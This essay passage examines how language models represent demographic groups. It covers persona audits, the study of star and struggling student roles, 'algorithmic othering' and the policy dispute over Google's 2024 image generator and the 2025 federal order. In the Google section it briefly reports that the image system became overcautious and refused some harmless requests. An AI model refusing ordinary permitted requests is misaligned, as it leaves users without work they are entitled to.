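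A standard can apply only to the process that produces many such stories. Even then, the case for population shares is weaker than for patients, because people don't read dragon stories to learn about demography. If the aim is for children to find heroes like themselves, exact proportions may not be enough. A child from a group with 2% of the population who reads 50 stories from a model that matches population shares has a 36% chance of never meeting a hero from that group. A publisher could reasonably choose a higher share for small groups. A model that almost never wrote about them unless a parent asked would be much harder to defend.

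### More women engineers than the workforce has

Women made up 78% of the engineers Gemini 2.5 generated in the persona audit, compared with 15% of employed engineers. This gap is clearly an error if a company uses the profiles to estimate who will buy an engineering tool. Van der Linden and colleagues note that portraying women in high-status jobs where they are scarce could also be aspirational. They cite research in which counter-stereotypical role models increased people's motivation and confidence.

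The goal of equal representation doesn't justify the 78% figure, which is also 28 points above an even split. Someone who defends it has to argue that fiction or personas should overcompensate for the real imbalance, and explain why the same reasoning wouldn't call for more male nurses.

The salaries in the same profiles create a problem for the opposite view, that outputs should always match reality. In the official statistics, male software developers earn about $14,000 a year more than female ones, and the median gap in favor of men across the occupations with enough data was $7,592. In the profiles, the median gap was zero for three of the four models and $750 for Gemini. If outputs should always match reality, these smaller gaps are a distortion, and the models should give the women in their profiles lower salaries. That would be right for a simulation of the labor market, but few people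 would want it in a story about an engineer. This suggests that even people who hold this view apply it selectively.

### What matching shares can hide

A group may appear in proportion to its population share and still be given the worst roles. For school settings, Shieh and colleagues requested 75,000 neutral stories about a student who excels and another 75,000 in which a star student helps a struggling one. The table shows how many times three common names appeared in each role.

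| Name | Neutral stories | Star student | Struggling student |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Maria | 550 | 364 | 13,580 |
| Sarah | 11,699 | 10,925 | 5,939 |
| John | 5,915 | 5,239 | 3,005 |

The name Maria appeared in fewer than 1% of the neutral stories, but Maria was the struggling student in 18% of the stories about help. She needed help about 37 times as often as she gave it, while Sarah and John were more often the helpers. In the name table that Shieh and colleagues used, 72.3% of people named Maria are Hispanic.

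A tally that ignored roles could miss such a pattern. Suppose a model writes 100 stories, each with one star student who helps one struggling student, and 38 of the 200 characters are Hispanic. That is 19%, almost exactly the census share, so a goodness-of-fit test would show no significant difference. But all 38 could be struggling students, which would make Hispanic characters 38% of the struggling students and none of the star students. To detect this, the auditor has to count each role separately.

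The pattern extended well beyond Maria. Shieh and colleagues divided each group's share of the dependent roles by its share of the helping roles, separately for men and women in each racial group, model and setting. Asian, Black, Hispanic and Middle Eastern characters were mainly in the dependent role in 104 of 120 combinations, and White characters in 1 of 30. In one of the exceptions, PaLM 2 gave the name Amari, borne mostly by Black people, to the star student 1,251 times and to the struggling student twice.

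Separate counts for each role still don't measure how the stories portray the characters. In one story by Claude 2.0, Maria, a native Spanish speaker who recently moved from Mexico, struggles in Spanish class until John tutors her. The word "Inuit" appeared in 13 stories about people, and 12 of those were about a sick patient. More stories like these would bring the Inuit share closer to the census figure without improving the portrayal.

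*A Tale of Two Identities* (Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied how models portray racial groups when the groups' shares are fixed. The researchers asked 126 Americans to describe themselves, their values and an average day, among other things. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions as each participant, given the participant's race either alone or with details such as age, gender and occupation. With four levels of detail and three models, this produced 1,512 personas. Their racial mix matched the participants' by design, so a comparison of shares would have found no gap.

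The answers were still very different. The human participants mostly used everyday words such as "work", "people" and "family", whatever their race. The personas from minority groups relied on words such as "heritage", "resilience" and, for Hispanic characters, "abuela", the Spanish word for grandmother. The tone was flattering, so a search for hostile language would have missed the stereotypes. One program, which scored positive sentiment on a scale from −1 to +1, gave the Hispanic personas 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48.

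The personas within each minority group were also more alike. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues scored how much the answers within each group differed in meaning. When the prompt specified only race, the White personas scored 1.684, the Asian ones 1.110 and the American Indian and Alaska Native ones 1.101. All the human groups scored between 1.857 and 1.974. The published formula can't give an average much above 1 for groups of this size, so the scores may have been doubled. That would not affect the comparison between groups.

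The models mentioned race more partly because every prompt specified one, while the survey avoided drawing participants' attention to identity categories. That difference in design can't easily explain why the White personas varied so much more than the others, since their prompts specified race too. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues call the result "algorithmic othering", meaning that a model makes a minority identity highly visible while reducing the people who have it to a type.

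### The political dispute

In February 2024, users found that the image generator in Google's Gemini produced images of people of color in Nazi-era German uniforms. Google suspended the generator's ability to make images of people and explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people without accounting for requests where a range was clearly wrong. Google said the system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests.

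In its statement, Google still defended variety for general requests, such as a picture of football players, because its users live all over the world. It promised accuracy for requests that specified a kind of person or a historical setting. This standard depends on the task and sets no target percentages. The failure came partly from using the wrong benchmark, since a mix that might suit a present-day crowd is wrong for the German army of 1943.

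Van der Linden and colleagues mention the soldiers as an example of over-representation that distorts history. They also cite Google's statement to support the idea that diversity tuning explains the women engineers in Gemini 2.5's profiles. But the statement was about an earlier image generator, so it is weak evidence about the cause of a pattern in a later model's text.

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers only the language models that federal agencies buy. Under its two principles, models should be truthful and historically accurate when users want facts, and they should be ideologically neutral. The order lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs as an example of "diversity, equity, and inclusion", which it treats as a threat to reliable AI. Without naming Google, it also cites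 a model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the American Founding Fathers.

Supporters of this approach argue that a company that quietly adjusts who appears in its outputs imposes its own view of society on users who asked for something else. Critics answer that leaving the outputs alone isn't neutral, because the choice of training text and the later training already determine the shares. The persona audit has evidence for both sides. Gemini's surplus of women engineers looks like overcorrection, but all four models also left Black workers almost entirely out of typical occupations.

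The order doesn't define an unmanipulated share. If a company adjusted its model until the share of Black workers in its generated profiles matched labor statistics, the profiles would be more accurate, but the company would also have deliberately changed racial representation. The order leaves some room for such choices, since it allows ideological judgments that the user has requested or can readily see.

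In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget issued guidance on applying the order. Agencies are to write the two principles into their contracts and obtain from vendors information such as a model's documentation and rules for acceptable use, and a way for users to report outputs that violate the principles. The guidance sets no target shares for social groups and doesn't require a comparison with the census, so an agency that wanted to audit representation would still have to choose and defend its own benchmark.
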